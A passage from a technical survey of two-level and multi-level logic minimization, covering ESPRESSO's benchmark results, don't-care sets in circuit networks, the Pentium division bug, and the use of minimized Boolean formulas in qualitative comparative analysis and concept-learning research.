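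Essential cubes also give a lower bound on the size of a cover, since every prime cover contains them all. Two of the 17 functions with too many prime implicants to list, shift and ts10, have 100 and 128 essential cubes. ESPRESSO found covers of those sizes, so both covers are minimum. But for pdc, another of the 17, the lower bound is only two cubes, while the best known cover had 100.

### Random functions

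Rudell reported 11 further functions separately because they behaved differently. Each output in their truth tables was set randomly to 0, 1 or don't-care, and 41 to 87 percent of the entries were don't-cares. Scattering the values this way produces a great many prime implicants and very few essential ones, and most of the 11 functions have a cyclic core.

On one of them, test3, Prestol-II found a cover of 552 cubes and ESPRESSO found one of 558. Because the two programs agreed so closely, people assumed that both were near the minimum. ESPRESSO's strong mode then found a cover of 491 cubes. On test2 it saved 123 cubes out of 1,118, though the run took seven hours. On ex1010, the Leuven group reported a cover of 246 cubes, compared with 264 for ESPRESSO's strong mode.

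The agreement on test3 was misleading because both programs could have stalled for similar reasons. Only an exact answer or a lower bound would have shown how far they were from the minimum. *Minimization Algorithms for Multiple-Valued Programmable Logic Arrays* (Tirumalai and Butler, 1991) compared three heuristics for logic with four values instead of two, on thousands of random functions small enough to solve exactly. These programs, by contrast, did best on different functions, although their averages were nearly the same and reasonably close to the minimum. Running all three and keeping the smallest result was therefore better than relying on any one.

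They chose random functions to avoid the bias of a hand-picked test set, and they point out that the original ESPRESSO comparison with MINI, PRESTO and POP used 56 specially chosen functions. But Rudell's results show that a program's score on random tables poorly predicts its performance on chip designs, and vice versa.

### The hard cases after 1986

Exact methods improved by no longer listing every prime implicant. A later version of Rudell's solver, ESPRESSO-EXACT, completed 114 of the 134 functions. *ESPRESSO-SIGNATURE* (McGeer, Sanghavi and colleagues, 1993) solved 14 of the remaining 20. For three more, it derived the covering problem but could not solve it.

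Their method represents a set of prime implicants by the cube in which they all intersect. This saves work on the formula ab + a'c, for example, whose third prime implicant is the consensus bc. The input 110 lies only in ab, while 111 lies in both ab and bc, whose intersection is abc. That cube lies inside ab, so any set of prime implicants that covers 110 also covers 111, and the program can ignore 111. Likewise, any set that covers 001 also covers 011. Only ab and a'c are left to consider, and the program never has to generate bc. On a formula with a million prime implicants, most of them may be unnecessary in the same way.

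In *A New Viewpoint on Two-Level Logic Minimization*, Coudert, Madre and Fraisse (1993) stored whole sets of cubes in a compact data structure and applied the deletion rules to the sets instead of to each cube in turn. The amount of computation this takes does not depend on how many prime implicants or inputs with output 1 the function has. Applying the rules leaves the cyclic core, the part of the chart that no rule can simplify. They were the first to compute the core for every function in the MCNC benchmark, a widely used collection of test circuits. The core still has to be solved by search, which can fail when the core is large.

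New exact answers made it possible to check ESPRESSO on functions that Rudell had to leave out. In *An Iterative Technique for Improved Two-level Logic Minimization*, Shenoy, Saluja and Khatri found that ESPRESSO used 145 cubes on pdc, about 50 percent more than the minimum of 96, though they call a gap that large rare. On spla, which neither of the 1986 programs could solve, the exact method found 248 cubes in less than five seconds, compared with ESPRESSO's 260. ESPRESSO matched the exact answer on 96 of 154 functions from the ESPRESSO distribution. The other 58 include functions on which the exact program ran out of time after 40 minutes, so ESPRESSO may have found the minimum for some of those too.

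Shenoy and colleagues think the reduce step is the weakest of ESPRESSO's main steps, because it explores too few ways of shrinking the cover. They run ESPRESSO, set aside the largest cubes of the result as part of the final answer, and treat everything those cubes cover as a don't-care. This gives the remaining cubes more freedom to shrink and regrow in the next run. The method improved 27 of the 58 covers, by up to 18 percent. Ten rounds typically took about twice as long as a single run of ESPRESSO. On pdc, they removed 26 cubes, roughly half of the excess.

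Another weakness is that ESPRESSO's answer depends on the cover it starts from. Hlavicka and Fišer designed their program BOOM to depend on it less. BOOM builds each implicant by starting with a large cube and adding literals until the cube contains no forbidden input. It uses the original cover only as a guide to which literals to add.

### Why working designs were easier

ESPRESSO's total on the solved functions was about 1 percent above the minimum, although Dick and Umans's theorem rules out a guarantee of coming that close unless P = NP. The theorem is about the worst formulas of each length, whereas the test set consists mainly of PLAs that were useful to engineers.

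Rudell's grades suggest why these functions are easier. Nearly half of the 134 have no cyclic core, so once the essential cubes are in place, the deletion rules determine the rest of the cover. An industrial PLA called in6 has 33 inputs, 23 outputs and 6,174 prime implicants, but 40 of the 54 cubes in its minimum cover are essential, so the program has to choose only 14. In 9sym, by contrast, none of the 1,680 prime implicants is essential. Control logic often consists of separate cases, each with its own condition, which may be why so many input combinations in the industrial PLAs are covered by only one prime implicant.

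The choice of test functions also explains part of the 1 percent, which makes the result less impressive. Some of the industrial PLAs in the test set were already as small as possible. The original table for in6 had 54 rows, the minimum, and the one for vg2 had its minimum of 110. A minimizer can score perfectly on such functions without removing anything. The set also favours functions that people could build in the early 1980s. An engineer whose function needed 30,000 cubes would have looked for a different design and had no PLA to contribute.

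ESPRESSO was good enough for that kind of work to become standard. *Logic Synthesis* describes ESPRESSO and MIS, Berkeley's later program for multi-level logic, as the core engines of commercial synthesis tools. *ESPRESSO-GPU*, from 2021, presents a version for graphics processors, intended for functions that arise when a trained neural network is turned into logic. These functions can have very many variables or terms, and far more don't-cares than inputs with a required output. Conventional single-threaded programs become unwieldy at that size, and the parallel version ran 97 times faster than ESPRESSO-II on average.

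## Don't-care sets: inputs and signals whose values do not matter

### What the designer declares

The ring function from the first section gives 0 only on 011 and 100. If the designer learns that 011 will never arrive, only 100 still has to give 0, and the smallest formula shrinks from six literals to the three in a' + b + c. There is also now only one shortest cover instead of two, because only a' contains 000, only b contains 110 and only c contains 101. The area of a PLA stays the same, though, because three cubes still take up three rows.

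If the designer also makes 100 a don't-care, no input has to give 0, and the minimizer returns the constant 1. This formula is correct on all six remaining inputs, but it is useless as an explanation because it contains no condition on a, b or c. Someone who has only the formula can't tell whether the device always outputs 1 or whether the designer excluded every case in which it doesn't. Readers therefore need to know the don't-care set to interpret a short formula. The same is true when the excluded inputs are combinations of conditions that no case in a social data set shows, inputs ruled out as impossible for a classifier, or all prompts outside the task on which researchers study a language model.

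External don't-cares come from outside the circuit, and De Micheli, in *Boolean Methods for Multi-level Logic Synthesis*, separates two kinds. Some input patterns never occur. Others occur, but nothing outside the circuit then uses a particular output. For example, if the rest of the chip ignores a divider's quotient whenever another output signals "division by zero", the quotient bits are don't-cares for those inputs, but the error signal is not.

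Each don't-care doubles the number of functions that meet the specification. The decimal-digit circuit from the first section has six unused patterns, so the minimizer can choose among 2⁶ = 64 functions.

### Don't-cares inside a network

In multi-level logic, gates create don't-cares for one another, even if every input pattern can arrive and every output matters.

Satisfiability don't-cares are combinations of signals that can never occur. If a gate computes x = f, any combination in which x differs from f is impossible. For a whole network, this gives

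SDC = Σ (x ⊕ fₓ)

where ⊕ is exclusive-or and the sum is an OR over all internal gates. In one of De Micheli's examples, a gate computes x = a' + b and another computes y = abx + a'cx. The signal x can't be 1 when a is 1 and b is 0, and it can't be 0 when a is 0, so ab'x and a'x' are don't-cares for y. Adding ab'x to abx gives ax, and adding a'cx' to a'cx gives a'c. The second gate becomes y = ax + a'c, with four literals instead of six.

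Observability don't-cares are the cases in which a gate's value cannot affect any output. To find them for a gate x, one compares the network's output z with x set to 0 and with x set to 1:

ODCₓ = (z with x = 0) ≡ (z with x = 1)

The sign ≡ means that the two values are equal. If the network has several outputs, all of them have to be equal.

Another of De Micheli's examples has three gates, x = ab, y = bc and z = xy, so the output z is abc. The last column of the table shows the effect of replacing x with a and y with c at the same time.

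| abc | x | y | z | Does x affect z? | Does y affect z? | z after both replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no | no | 0 |
| 001 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no | no | 0 |
| 010 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no | no | 0 |
| 011 | 0 | 1 | 0 | yes | no | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no | no | 0 |
| 101 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no | no | **1** |
| 110 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no | yes | 0 |
| 111 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes | yes | 1 |

The value of x has no effect when y is 0, so ODCₓ = y' = b' + c', which includes six of the eight inputs. But the gate receives only a and b, so it must output the same value on 110, where x doesn't matter, and 111, where it does. A combination of the gate's own inputs is a don't-care only if the gate's value is unobservable on every network input that produces the combination. Combinations that no network input produces meet this condition automatically, so the condition also covers the satisfiability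 don't-cares.

When b is 0, y is 0 whatever c is, so x can take either value on the combinations 00 and 10 of a and b. When b is 1, c might also be 1, so x still has to be 0 on 01 and 1 on 11. The shortest formula that meets these requirements is a. The designer can replace the gate with a wire from a, and z is still abc.

This works because b goes to both gates and the two paths meet again at z. If x and y shared no inputs, x would still have no effect whenever y was 0, but no combination of x's inputs would guarantee that y was 0. Mishchenko and Brayton (2005), in *SAT-Based Complete Don't-Care Computation for Network Optimization*, describe such reconvergent paths as a prime reason for don't-cares.

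### Two safe changes that conflict

By the same argument, the designer could replace y = bc with c. Making both changes gives z = ac, which is wrong on 101. Each change is safe only if the other gate outputs 0 when b is 0, but after both changes neither gate receives b.

The same conflict appears in chip testing. Suppose a manufacturing fault makes the connection from b to gate x always carry 1, which turns x into a. No test can detect this fault, because z never changes. If the connection from b to y also has this fault, a test with input 101 detects the problem. De Micheli describes a simplification method in which a program looks for an undetectable fault, replaces the signal with the constant, and then searches the changed network again.

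To describe the freedom exactly, we have to treat the two gates together. On input 111, the pair (x, y) must be (1, 1), and on the other seven inputs it can be anything except (1, 1). Separate don't-care sets for x and y can't express the condition that x and y are not both 1. De Micheli calls the joint description a Boolean relation and notes that programs use approximations instead because it takes so much computation.

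Saburo Muroga's group at the University of Illinois developed an early remedy based on permissible functions. A function is permissible at a point in a network if it can replace the one there without changing the network's outputs. A report on the idea dates from 1976 (The Online Books Page, *More about Saburo Muroga*). *The transduction method* (Muroga, Kambayashi and colleagues, 1989) starts with a network designed in any conventional way and transforms it to reduce the number of gates, without guaranteeing a minimum. To prevent conflicts, the method can rank the gates and restrict each gate's set of replacement functions to those that stay permissible whatever replacements are made at higher-ranked gates. The resulting sets are called compatible.

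Muroga's group computed these sets for networks of NOR gates, which output 1 only when all their inputs are 0. In *The use of observability and external don't cares for the simplification*, Savoj and Brayton (1990) extended the method to gates that compute any function and added it to MIS-II, a version of Berkeley's multi-level logic minimization program.

If y ranks first in the three-gate network, it keeps its whole set, a' + b'. An input then counts as a don't-care for x only if x has no effect there and either y has to keep its present value or x would have no effect whatever y was. As a formula,

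CODCₓ = (ODCₓ for both values of y) + ODCₓ · (ODC_y)'

The first term is empty, because ODCₓ is y', which is false when y is 1. The second is y'x, which equals abc', so the don't-care set for x shrinks from six inputs to one, 110. Replacing x with a is not allowed, because it would change x's value on 100 and 101, but y can still become c. If x ranked first, x could become a, but y could not become c.

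Compatible sets let a program simplify many gates independently, but they rule out some changes that would have caused no conflict. Mishchenko and Brayton instead compute the full don't-care set for one gate, simplify that gate immediately, and compute the next gate's set from the changed network. Once x has been simplified to a wire from a, y affects the output whenever a is 1. Every combination of b and c can occur with a = 1, so y has no don't-cares left and stays as bc. On average, the full sets contained about 20 percent more don't-care combinations than the compatible ones. Processing the gates from the outputs back towards the inputs gave the best results.

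### Keeping the computation local

Full don't-care sets can be very large. The term for a single gate x = ab expands to three cubes, abx' + a'x + b'x, so a network of 10,000 such gates has 30,000 cubes in more than 10,000 variables. Most of these cubes are irrelevant to the gate being simplified. Even smaller sets could be too large for a two-level minimizer. Rudell describes a control circuit with 93 states whose binary description had over 100 inputs, over 100 outputs and more than 5,000 don't-care terms. The earlier C version of ESPRESSO could not minimize it, but ESPRESSO-MV later did by treating the state as one variable with many values.

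A program can compute observability don't-cares gate by gate, working back from the output, if the network has no reconvergent paths. When paths split and rejoin, their effects interact and this method fails. A program can instead write every signal as a function of the network's inputs, usually as a binary decision diagram (BDD), a graph that stores repeated parts of a function only once. On some networks, the diagrams become too large to build.

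Researchers at Berkeley began to filter don't-care sets in the late 1980s. In *Multi-Level Logic Simplification Using Don't Cares and Filters*, Saldanha, Wang and colleagues (1989) apply a two-level minimizer to each part of a network, using don't-care sets that represent the structure around that part. A filter discards terms that are unlikely to help, such as those for gates that share no inputs with the gate being simplified. Filtering can't introduce an error, because it only reduces the minimizer's choices. In *Fast two-level logic minimizers for multi-level logic synthesis*, Savoj, Malik and Brayton (1989) report that a simple filter was "extremely effective". They also designed two minimizers for this setting. Both gave better results than ESPRESSO, and one took fewer than 700 lines of new code.

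Mishchenko and Brayton compute each gate's don't-cares using only a window of the network around it. A 2 × 2 window includes the gates up to two levels before and two levels after that gate, along with nearby reconvergent paths. They assume that any combination of signals can enter the window and that every signal leaving it matters. They may therefore miss some don't-cares, but every one they find is valid in the whole network.

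Within the window, the program compares the logic with a copy in which the gate's output is inverted. If some input makes the outputs of the two versions differ, the gate's value matters for that input, and the program records the combination of values on the gate's own inputs as one for which the gate's output must be preserved. The program finds many of these combinations quickly by trying random inputs. A SAT solver, which looks for values that make a formula true, then searches for any that are missing. Once it proves there are no more, the remaining combinations are don't-cares.

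For gate x in the three-gate network, inputs 011 and 111 show that the combinations 01 and 11 matter. The solver would prove that x has no effect when b is 0. A gate with k inputs has up to 2ᵏ combinations to list, so the method suits gates with up to about ten inputs.

Mishchenko and Brayton first compared the three kinds of don't-care set using BDDs. These are six of their test circuits, with the number of literals and the run time for each method:

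| Circuit | Literals at the start | Compatible sets | Full sets | Full sets in 2 × 2 windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dalu | 2,976 | 2,140 (64.8 s) | 1,741 (2.1 s) | 2,250 (0.8 s) |
| des | 6,101 | 5,677 (8.1 s) | 5,616 (3.7 s) | 5,920 (3.7 s) |
| i10 | 4,355 | failed | 3,809 (82.2 s) | 3,853 (1.2 s) |
| c1355 | 992 | 984 (22.8 s) | 992 (86.7 s) | 992 (0.2 s) |
| c2670 | 1,570 | 1,189 (4.9 s) | 1,215 (2.8 s) | 1,411 (0.3 s) |
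| c7552 | 4,750 | failed | 4,057 (50.0 s) | 4,079 (1.4 s) |

Over the whole test set, full sets removed 14 percent of the literals on average and windows removed 10 percent. Compatible sets removed 12 percent on the 11 circuits where that program finished. The windowed version took 7 percent as long as the program with compatible sets, though part of the gap may be due to differences in how the programs were written. Results also varied widely between circuits. Windows kept nearly all of the full sets' saving on i10 and c7552 but lost more than half of it on c2670.

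A second experiment used SAT and windows on circuits too large for the BDD programs. The number of literals fell by 7 to 39 percent, with an average of 21 percent. One circuit went from 52,276 literals to 33,017 in 13.5 seconds on a 1.6 GHz computer. SAT was about 20 percent faster than BDDs in 1 × 1 windows and more than seven times faster in 4 × 4 windows. The saving does not come from don't-cares alone, because the program also tries giving a gate different inputs, a step called resubstitution.

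*Interconnect-Aware Logic Resynthesis for Multi-Die FPGAs* (2026) uses resubstitution to reduce the number of connections between pieces of silicon, or dies. An FPGA is a chip whose logic engineers can reprogram, and large ones consist of several dies with a limited number of connections between them. In the paper's example, a gate computes a ⊕ d, and a comes from another die. The gate's own die already has the signal Y = a ⊕ b ⊕ c. The gate's value matters only when b equals c, and then Y equals a, so Y ⊕ d can replace a ⊕ d. The two functions differ on all eight don't-care rows of the 16-row truth table, but the circuit still works correctly and needs only one connection between the dies instead of two.

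### When a declared don't-care occurs

A program can prove an internal don't-care from the network itself, but an external one depends on the designer's assumptions about what will happen in use. If an excluded input does arrive, the circuit gives whatever output made the formula short, and nothing marks that output as meaningless.

The 6502, the processor in the Apple II, defined only 151 of its 256 possible instruction codes. In simplified form, one row of its decoding grid matches codes of the form 101011-1 and loads register A, while another matches 1010111- and loads register X. The undefined code 10101111 matches both patterns, so it loads both registers. Some other undefined codes stop the processor until it is reset. Some programmers used undefined codes deliberately, and their programs could fail on later versions of the chip.

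An error of this kind was far more expensive in Intel's 1993 Pentium processor. The chip divides by repeatedly looking up the next digit of the quotient, from −2 to 2, in a table with 2,048 entries. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) reconstructs the table from photographs of the chip. Intel had used ESPRESSO to fit the table into a PLA with 112 rows. Engineers believed that division could never reach certain parts of the table and filled them with 0. But the boundary was in the wrong place, so 16 entries held 0 instead of 2, and some divisions could reach five of them. At the next step, the algorithm can correct a digit that is slightly off, but it can't recover from a 0 in place of a 2.

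Only about one in nine billion random divisions went wrong. But real data are not random, and *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug* (Pratt, 2005) describes a much worse case. When Pratt subtracted one millionth from small integers and then divided them, about one division in 400 had a relative error of at least one in a million. Intel eventually offered to replace every faulty chip, at a cost of $475 million. It blamed a script that had left out five entries, but the pattern of all 16 missing entries better fits a mathematical mistake about the boundary.

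Intel repaired the table by filling all the unused entries with 2. This removed the jagged boundary between the 2s and the 0s, and the PLA shrank from 112 rows to 74, so the original zeros had made the circuit larger as well as wrong. If the engineers had declared the unused entries as don't-cares, ESPRESSO could have considered the smaller table from the start. But the five reachable entries would then have been correct only if 2 happened to give a shorter cover.

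Pratt points out that testing all the parts of a system that are believed to be reachable can't expose this kind of mistake. Nobody writes a test for a table entry they think no division will use. Random tests are more likely to expose it, but here they would have needed billions of divisions.

Some designers now treat inputs as don't-cares even when those inputs could occur. *ReducedLUT* (Cassidy, Andronic and colleagues, 2024) compresses small neural networks built from lookup tables on an FPGA by treating every table entry that the training data never use as a don't-care. One network that classifies particle-physics data needed 3,299 of the chip's physical tables when compressed without don't-cares and 2,895 with them, and test accuracy remained at 72.525 percent. Filling the unused entries with random values lowered accuracy only to 72.494 percent. Across the networks tested, the method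 reduced the number of tables by a factor of up to 1.63 compared with conventional synthesis, and accuracy fell by at most 0.01 points.

Accuracy on the training data can't change, because every entry those data use keeps its value. The test data resemble the training data, so they seldom use the freed entries either. Data from another source might use those entries much more often, and the accuracy figures don't measure how the compressed network would perform on such data.

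## Minimized formulas as explanations of social data and concepts

### Rules for Nim

Hong, Cain and Ostapko presented MINI in 1974 and proposed using it for medical diagnosis and decision criteria as well as for chips. They also ran it on the game of Nim to recover rules for the losing positions. In Nim, two players take turns removing any number of objects from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. A position is losing if the player about to move will lose against correct play.

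Whether Nim has a short rule depends on the choice of variables. Suppose there are three heaps of at most three objects each, and the variables are the heap sizes. Of the 64 positions, 16 are losing. No two of these differ in only one heap, because a player could then move from one to the other by shrinking that heap, which would make the first a winning position. So no losing positions can merge, just as with exclusive-or, and every cover has to list all 16. But if the variables are the numbers of heaps with one, two and three objects, two cubes are enough for any number of heaps. A position is losing if the three counts are all even or all odd. A minimizer can find this rule only if someone first chooses these counts as the variables.

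### Qualitative comparative analysis

In 1987 the American sociologist Charles Ragin built a research method, qualitative comparative analysis (QCA), on the Quine-McCluskey procedure. The researcher takes a set of cases, such as countries, and records which conditions each one has and whether it has the outcome being studied. The researcher then sorts the cases into a truth table and minimizes it. Each term of the resulting formula is a combination of conditions that goes with the outcome, and different terms are alternative routes to it. Baumgartner and Falk describe QCA as widely used in the social and political sciences, business administration and management.

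Most such tables have empty rows. Six conditions give 64 rows, so a study of 30 countries leaves at least 34 empty. Baumgartner's *Parsimony and Causality* gives an invented example about western democracies. The conditions are a high share of native population (a), strong unions (b), strong left parties (c) and high gross national product (d), and the outcome is a high level of education.

| a | b | c | d | Outcome |
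|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No country has any of the other eight combinations. QCA offers three types of solution, which differ only in how they treat these empty rows. The conservative solution assumes that they all give 0. The parsimonious solution treats them all as don't-cares, as a chip designer would. The intermediate solution lets the minimizer use an empty row only if the researcher finds the outcome plausible for that row.

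| Solution | Empty rows set to 1 | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | none | ac + bcd + a'b'c'd |
| Intermediate, accepting only 0011 | 0011 | ac + cd + a'b'd |
| Intermediate, expecting every condition to help | 0011, 0101, 1001, 1101 | ac + d |
| Parsimonious | the same four, 1000 and 1100 | a + d |

The third row of the table uses a common method of deciding what is plausible, in which the researcher states in advance whether each condition should favour the outcome. A country with only a high national product has good education, so a country that also has strong unions should have it too, and the minimizer can use that assumption. It cannot assume that a country with conditions a and c would keep the outcome if it lost c, so c stays in the formula.

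All four formulas fit the eight observed rows perfectly, but they give different explanations. Left parties and unions both appear in the conservative solution, and neither appears in the parsimonious one.

### Which formula names the causes?

Baumgartner argues that only the parsimonious solution can be read causally. He relies on the philosopher J. L. Mackie's account, in which a cause is a non-redundant part of a combination of conditions that is sufficient for the effect, though other combinations may be sufficient too. Sufficiency alone is too weak, because a sufficient combination stays sufficient when irrelevant conditions are added. If some combination always brings good education, so does the same combination with a blond prime minister. One therefore has to remove every condition that the combination doesn't need to be sufficient. In the table, 1110 and 0110 differ only in a and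 have different outcomes, so a makes a difference. No such pair of rows exists for b or c.

Defenders of the intermediate solution object to the assumptions needed to obtain a + d. The minimizer sets the output for 1000 to 1, where 1000 represents a country with a high native share and no strong left parties. Baumgartner generated the table from a structure in which a high native share causes strong left parties, so no such country could exist. In real studies, the minimizer may likewise rely on combinations that contradict what researchers know, such as a pregnant man, an example given by the methodologists Carsten Schneider and Claudius Wagemann.

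Baumgartner accepts this objection but blames the algorithm. Quine-McCluskey can drop a condition only by merging two rows that differ in it, so it has to invent any row that is missing. His alternative, coincidence analysis, removes a condition and checks whether the remaining ones ever occur without the outcome. It can shorten a'b'c'd to d because every observed country with d has the outcome. ESPRESSO performs essentially the same check when it expands a cube against the OFF-set. The result is again a + d, so the disagreement is partly about what the formula means. It needs the invented rows if it is read as a prediction for all sixteen combinations, but not if it is read as a list of the conditions that make a difference among the observed cases.

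The example favours the parsimonious solution, though, because the missing rows are impossible by construction. In real data, a combination may be missing only because no country has it. If a country had combination 1000 and poor education, it would differ from 1010 only in c, so left parties would matter after all.

### Testing the solutions on known answers

Both sides have tested QCA by choosing a causal structure, generating error-free data from it and checking whether the method recovers it. Baumgartner and Alrik Thiem concluded from such tests that the conservative and intermediate solutions are unsuitable for causal inference. Adrian Duşa, who wrote the standard QCA software, used the same structure and concluded that the intermediate solution did best. Duşa wanted each term to guarantee the outcome, while Baumgartner and Thiem wanted each term to contain only real causes.

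Baumgartner (2021), in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis and robust sufficiency*, ran a much broader test of what Duşa seemed to be aiming for. He drew 1,000 random structures with five possible causes, each with a full truth table of 32 rows. He then deleted 2, 9 or 16 rows, duplicated some of the remaining cases at random, and replaced 0, 5 or 15 percent of the cases with wrong ones. Because he knew the full table, he could check every term QCA reported. In the language of logic minimization, he counted how many terms were implicants of the true function and how many were prime implicants.

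| What the researcher reports | Implicants, all trials | Prime implicants, trials without errors |
|---|---|---|
| Table rows, not minimized | 88% | 0% |
| Conservative solution | 83% | 28% |
| Intermediate, expecting every condition to help | between 63% and 83% | 58% |
| Intermediate, with correct expectations | between 63% and 83% | 60% |
| Parsimonious solution | 63% | 75% |

The parsimonious solution finds the most prime implicants, but more than a third of its terms are not implicants, because they leave out necessary conditions and so include combinations in which the outcome doesn't occur. Such a term may still contain only real causes, so it can pass Baumgartner's causal test. For example, QCA may return d when the true combination is c'd. Someone who used such a term as a recipe for producing the outcome would sometimes fail.

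Errors in the data mattered more than the choice of solution. With any errors present, the share of prime implicants in the parsimonious solution fell from 75 to 20 percent, which was still the best result. In the hardest setting, with half the rows missing and 15 percent of cases wrong, it was 7 percent.

A reviewer objected that these percentages favour the parsimonious solution because it has fewer terms. Baumgartner replied that a longer list also has more chances to score hits. That is a fair answer for a reader deciding whether to trust a given term, but the percentages don't measure how many of the true combinations a solution leaves out.

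### Several solutions of equal length

Minimization can also return more than one parsimonious solution. Baumgartner generated data from the structure ab' + c'd, then left out b and added an irrelevant condition, f. The data were graded, so a case could have a condition to some degree between 0 and 1. Terms seldom fit such data perfectly, so the researcher has to set a threshold for consistency, roughly the share of cases matching a term that also have the outcome.

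| Consistency threshold | Parsimonious solutions |
|---|---|
| 0.865 | c'df' + a'd, or c'df' + a'f |
| 0.85 | c'd |
| 0.75 | d |

The highest threshold gives two rival solutions, and both wrongly include f and the absence of a. Lowering the threshold by 0.015 leaves one correct term. Lowering it further removes c', a real cause. A researcher who didn't know the true structure would have no obvious way to choose among these thresholds.

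Solutions can tie even when the data are perfect. If a study observed all eight combinations and found the ring function, it would have two parsimonious solutions with no term in common. More cases of the same kind would give no reason to prefer either one, and a researcher who published only one would be hiding an arbitrary choice.

### Where the dispute stands

The disagreement is unresolved. *Introduction* (Haesebrouck and Thomann, 2022), which opens a special issue on the subject, describes several competing positions. One article in the issue recommends the conservative solution for studies that then trace the mechanism within individual cases. *Evaluating Boolean relationships in Configurational Comparative Methods* (2024) addresses the risk, in both QCA and coincidence analysis, of inferring wrong models from noisy, incomplete data. It argues for measures of fit that take account of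 all the relevant evidence.

Applied researchers often report several solutions. *Missing nurses cause missed care*, a study of Austrian hospitals, looked first at the conservative solutions and then at the parsimonious and intermediate ones. It cites Duşa's claim that a proper intermediate solution recovers a known causal structure better than the parsimonious one. Reporting all three at least lets readers see which conditions depend on assumptions about unobserved cases. Baumgartner and Falk report that coincidence analysis has become more common in public health.

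### Are short formulas easier to learn?

People might prefer a short formula because it is easier to grasp, whether or not it describes causes. Feldman tested a related idea in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000). He defined the Boolean complexity of a concept as the number of literals in its shortest formula, which could use brackets and didn't have to be an OR of ANDs. His 215 participants saw pictures of "amoebas" that varied in three or four features, such as the size and shape of the nucleus. For 10 to 20 seconds, depending on the concept, the screen showed which amoebas belonged to an invented species. Participants then classified every amoeba from memory.

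Across 41 types of concept, people made more mistakes when the formula was longer and fewer when the smaller group was labelled as the species. Together, these two factors explained about half of the variance in performance.

Feldman's formula lengths exactly matched the order of difficulty of six types of concept that Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins had studied in 1961. Each concept has three features and four members. People find type I easiest, then II, then III, IV and V, which are about equally hard, and VI hardest. However, Vigo (2006), in *A Note on the Complexity of Boolean Concepts*, used a procedure based on Quine-McCluskey and found shorter formulas than Feldman's for some of the types.

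| Type | Members | Feldman's length | Shortest formula | Its length | Invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 000, 001, 010, 011 | 1 | a' | 1 | 1.41 |
| II | 000, 001, 110, 111 | 4 | ab + a'b' | 4 | 1.00 |
| III | 000, 001, 010, 101 | 6 | a'c' + b'c | 4 | 0.87 |
| IV | 000, 001, 010, 100 | 6 | a'(b' + c') + b'c' | 5 | 0.87 |
| V | 000, 001, 010, 111 | 6 | a'(b' + c') + abc | 6 | 0.71 |
| VI | 000, 011, 101, 110 | 10 | a(b'c + bc') + a'(bc + b'c') | 10 | 0 |

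Feldman had used a heuristic that factors out common terms. In type III, it factored a' out of three members and described the fourth, 101, separately. Pairing 101 with 001 instead saves two literals. If difficulty followed the correct lengths, type III would be as easy as type II, and types III, IV and V would differ in difficulty. The experiments contradict this. *Categorical invariance and structural complexity in human concept learning* (Vigo, 2009) reports that 9 of Feldman's 41 values were not minimal. Feldman justified the heuristic by noting that exact minimization is intractable, but that applies to large problems, and these concepts have at most 16 possible objects.

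The incorrect lengths fit the 1961 results better than the correct ones. One explanation is that people also settle for the first reasonable grouping they notice, and later experiments did find participants using longer rules than necessary. Vigo proposes a different measure, invariance, which doesn't require finding a formula. For each feature, it uses the fraction of members that remain members when that feature is flipped. Invariance is the square root of the sum of the squares of these fractions. If flipping a feature turns one member into another, McCluskey's procedure would also merge the two in its first round. Among concepts of equal size, those with higher invariance should be easier to learn. By this measure, type II should be easier than type III, and III and IV should be equally hard, though V should be slightly harder.

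These experiments only indirectly support the idea that short formulas make good explanations. Participants learned from pictures and never had to read a formula, and no concept had more than four features. In *The logic of human learning*, Chater (2000) called the result important within the restricted domain of Boolean concepts and asked how far it would generalize. *Interpretable classifiers for tabular data via feature selection and discretization* (2024) describes extremely short formulas as "directly intelligible", which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports.

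Some researchers limit the formula's length and accept some errors. *Short Boolean Formulas as Explanations in Practice* (Jaakkola, Janhunen and colleagues, 2023) defines an explanation of length k as the formula of that length with the smallest error on the attribute to be explained. On Baumgartner's table, the best formulas with one literal are a, c and d, and each gets six of the eight rows right. With two literals, a + d gets all eight right.

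## Multi-level synthesis and its unknown distance from the optimum

### Why chips outgrew two levels

In the 1980s chip designers increasingly needed functions for which even the smallest OR of ANDs was far too large. *Synthesis of Multi-Level Boolean Networks* (Villa, Brayton and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, 2010) gives the example (a + b)(c + d)(e + f)..., which has n literals for n variables. Multiplying it out gives a cube for every way of picking one variable from each bracket. With 20 variables, 20 literals become 10,240, and with 40 variables, 40 literals become about 21 million. All these cubes are essential prime implicants, so the long formula is already the minimum cover and ESPRESSO can't shorten it.

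Multi-level logic lets a designer build the brackets directly, but it makes the result much harder to judge. For a PLA, the number of cubes measures the area, and an exact solver can often prove that number minimal. For a multi-level network, designers usually count literals, which correspond to transistors in common kinds of gate, but this count leaves out the wiring. Delay matters too, since a signal may pass through many gates, and a faster circuit is often larger. Villa and colleagues write that there is "no established theory of optimum multi-level implementations", so designers rely on heuristics.

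Brackets can also create ties where two-level logic has none. The function that returns 1 when at least two of a, b and c are 1 has only one minimum cover, ab + ac + bc. With brackets, it has three equally short formulas: ab + c(a + b), bc + a(b + c) and ac + b(a + c).

Programs usually work in two steps. Logic optimization restructures the network without taking into account which gates a factory offers, and technology mapping then builds the result from those gates. This division makes the problem manageable, but the best network for the first step may not lead to the best chip. IBM's LSS, which improved circuits through local transformations, was the first program of this kind used in industry. MIS followed at Berkeley in the mid-1980s. In 1992 Berkeley released SIS, which extended MIS to circuits with registers and became the standard program for comparing new algorithms.

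### Factoring formulas like polynomials

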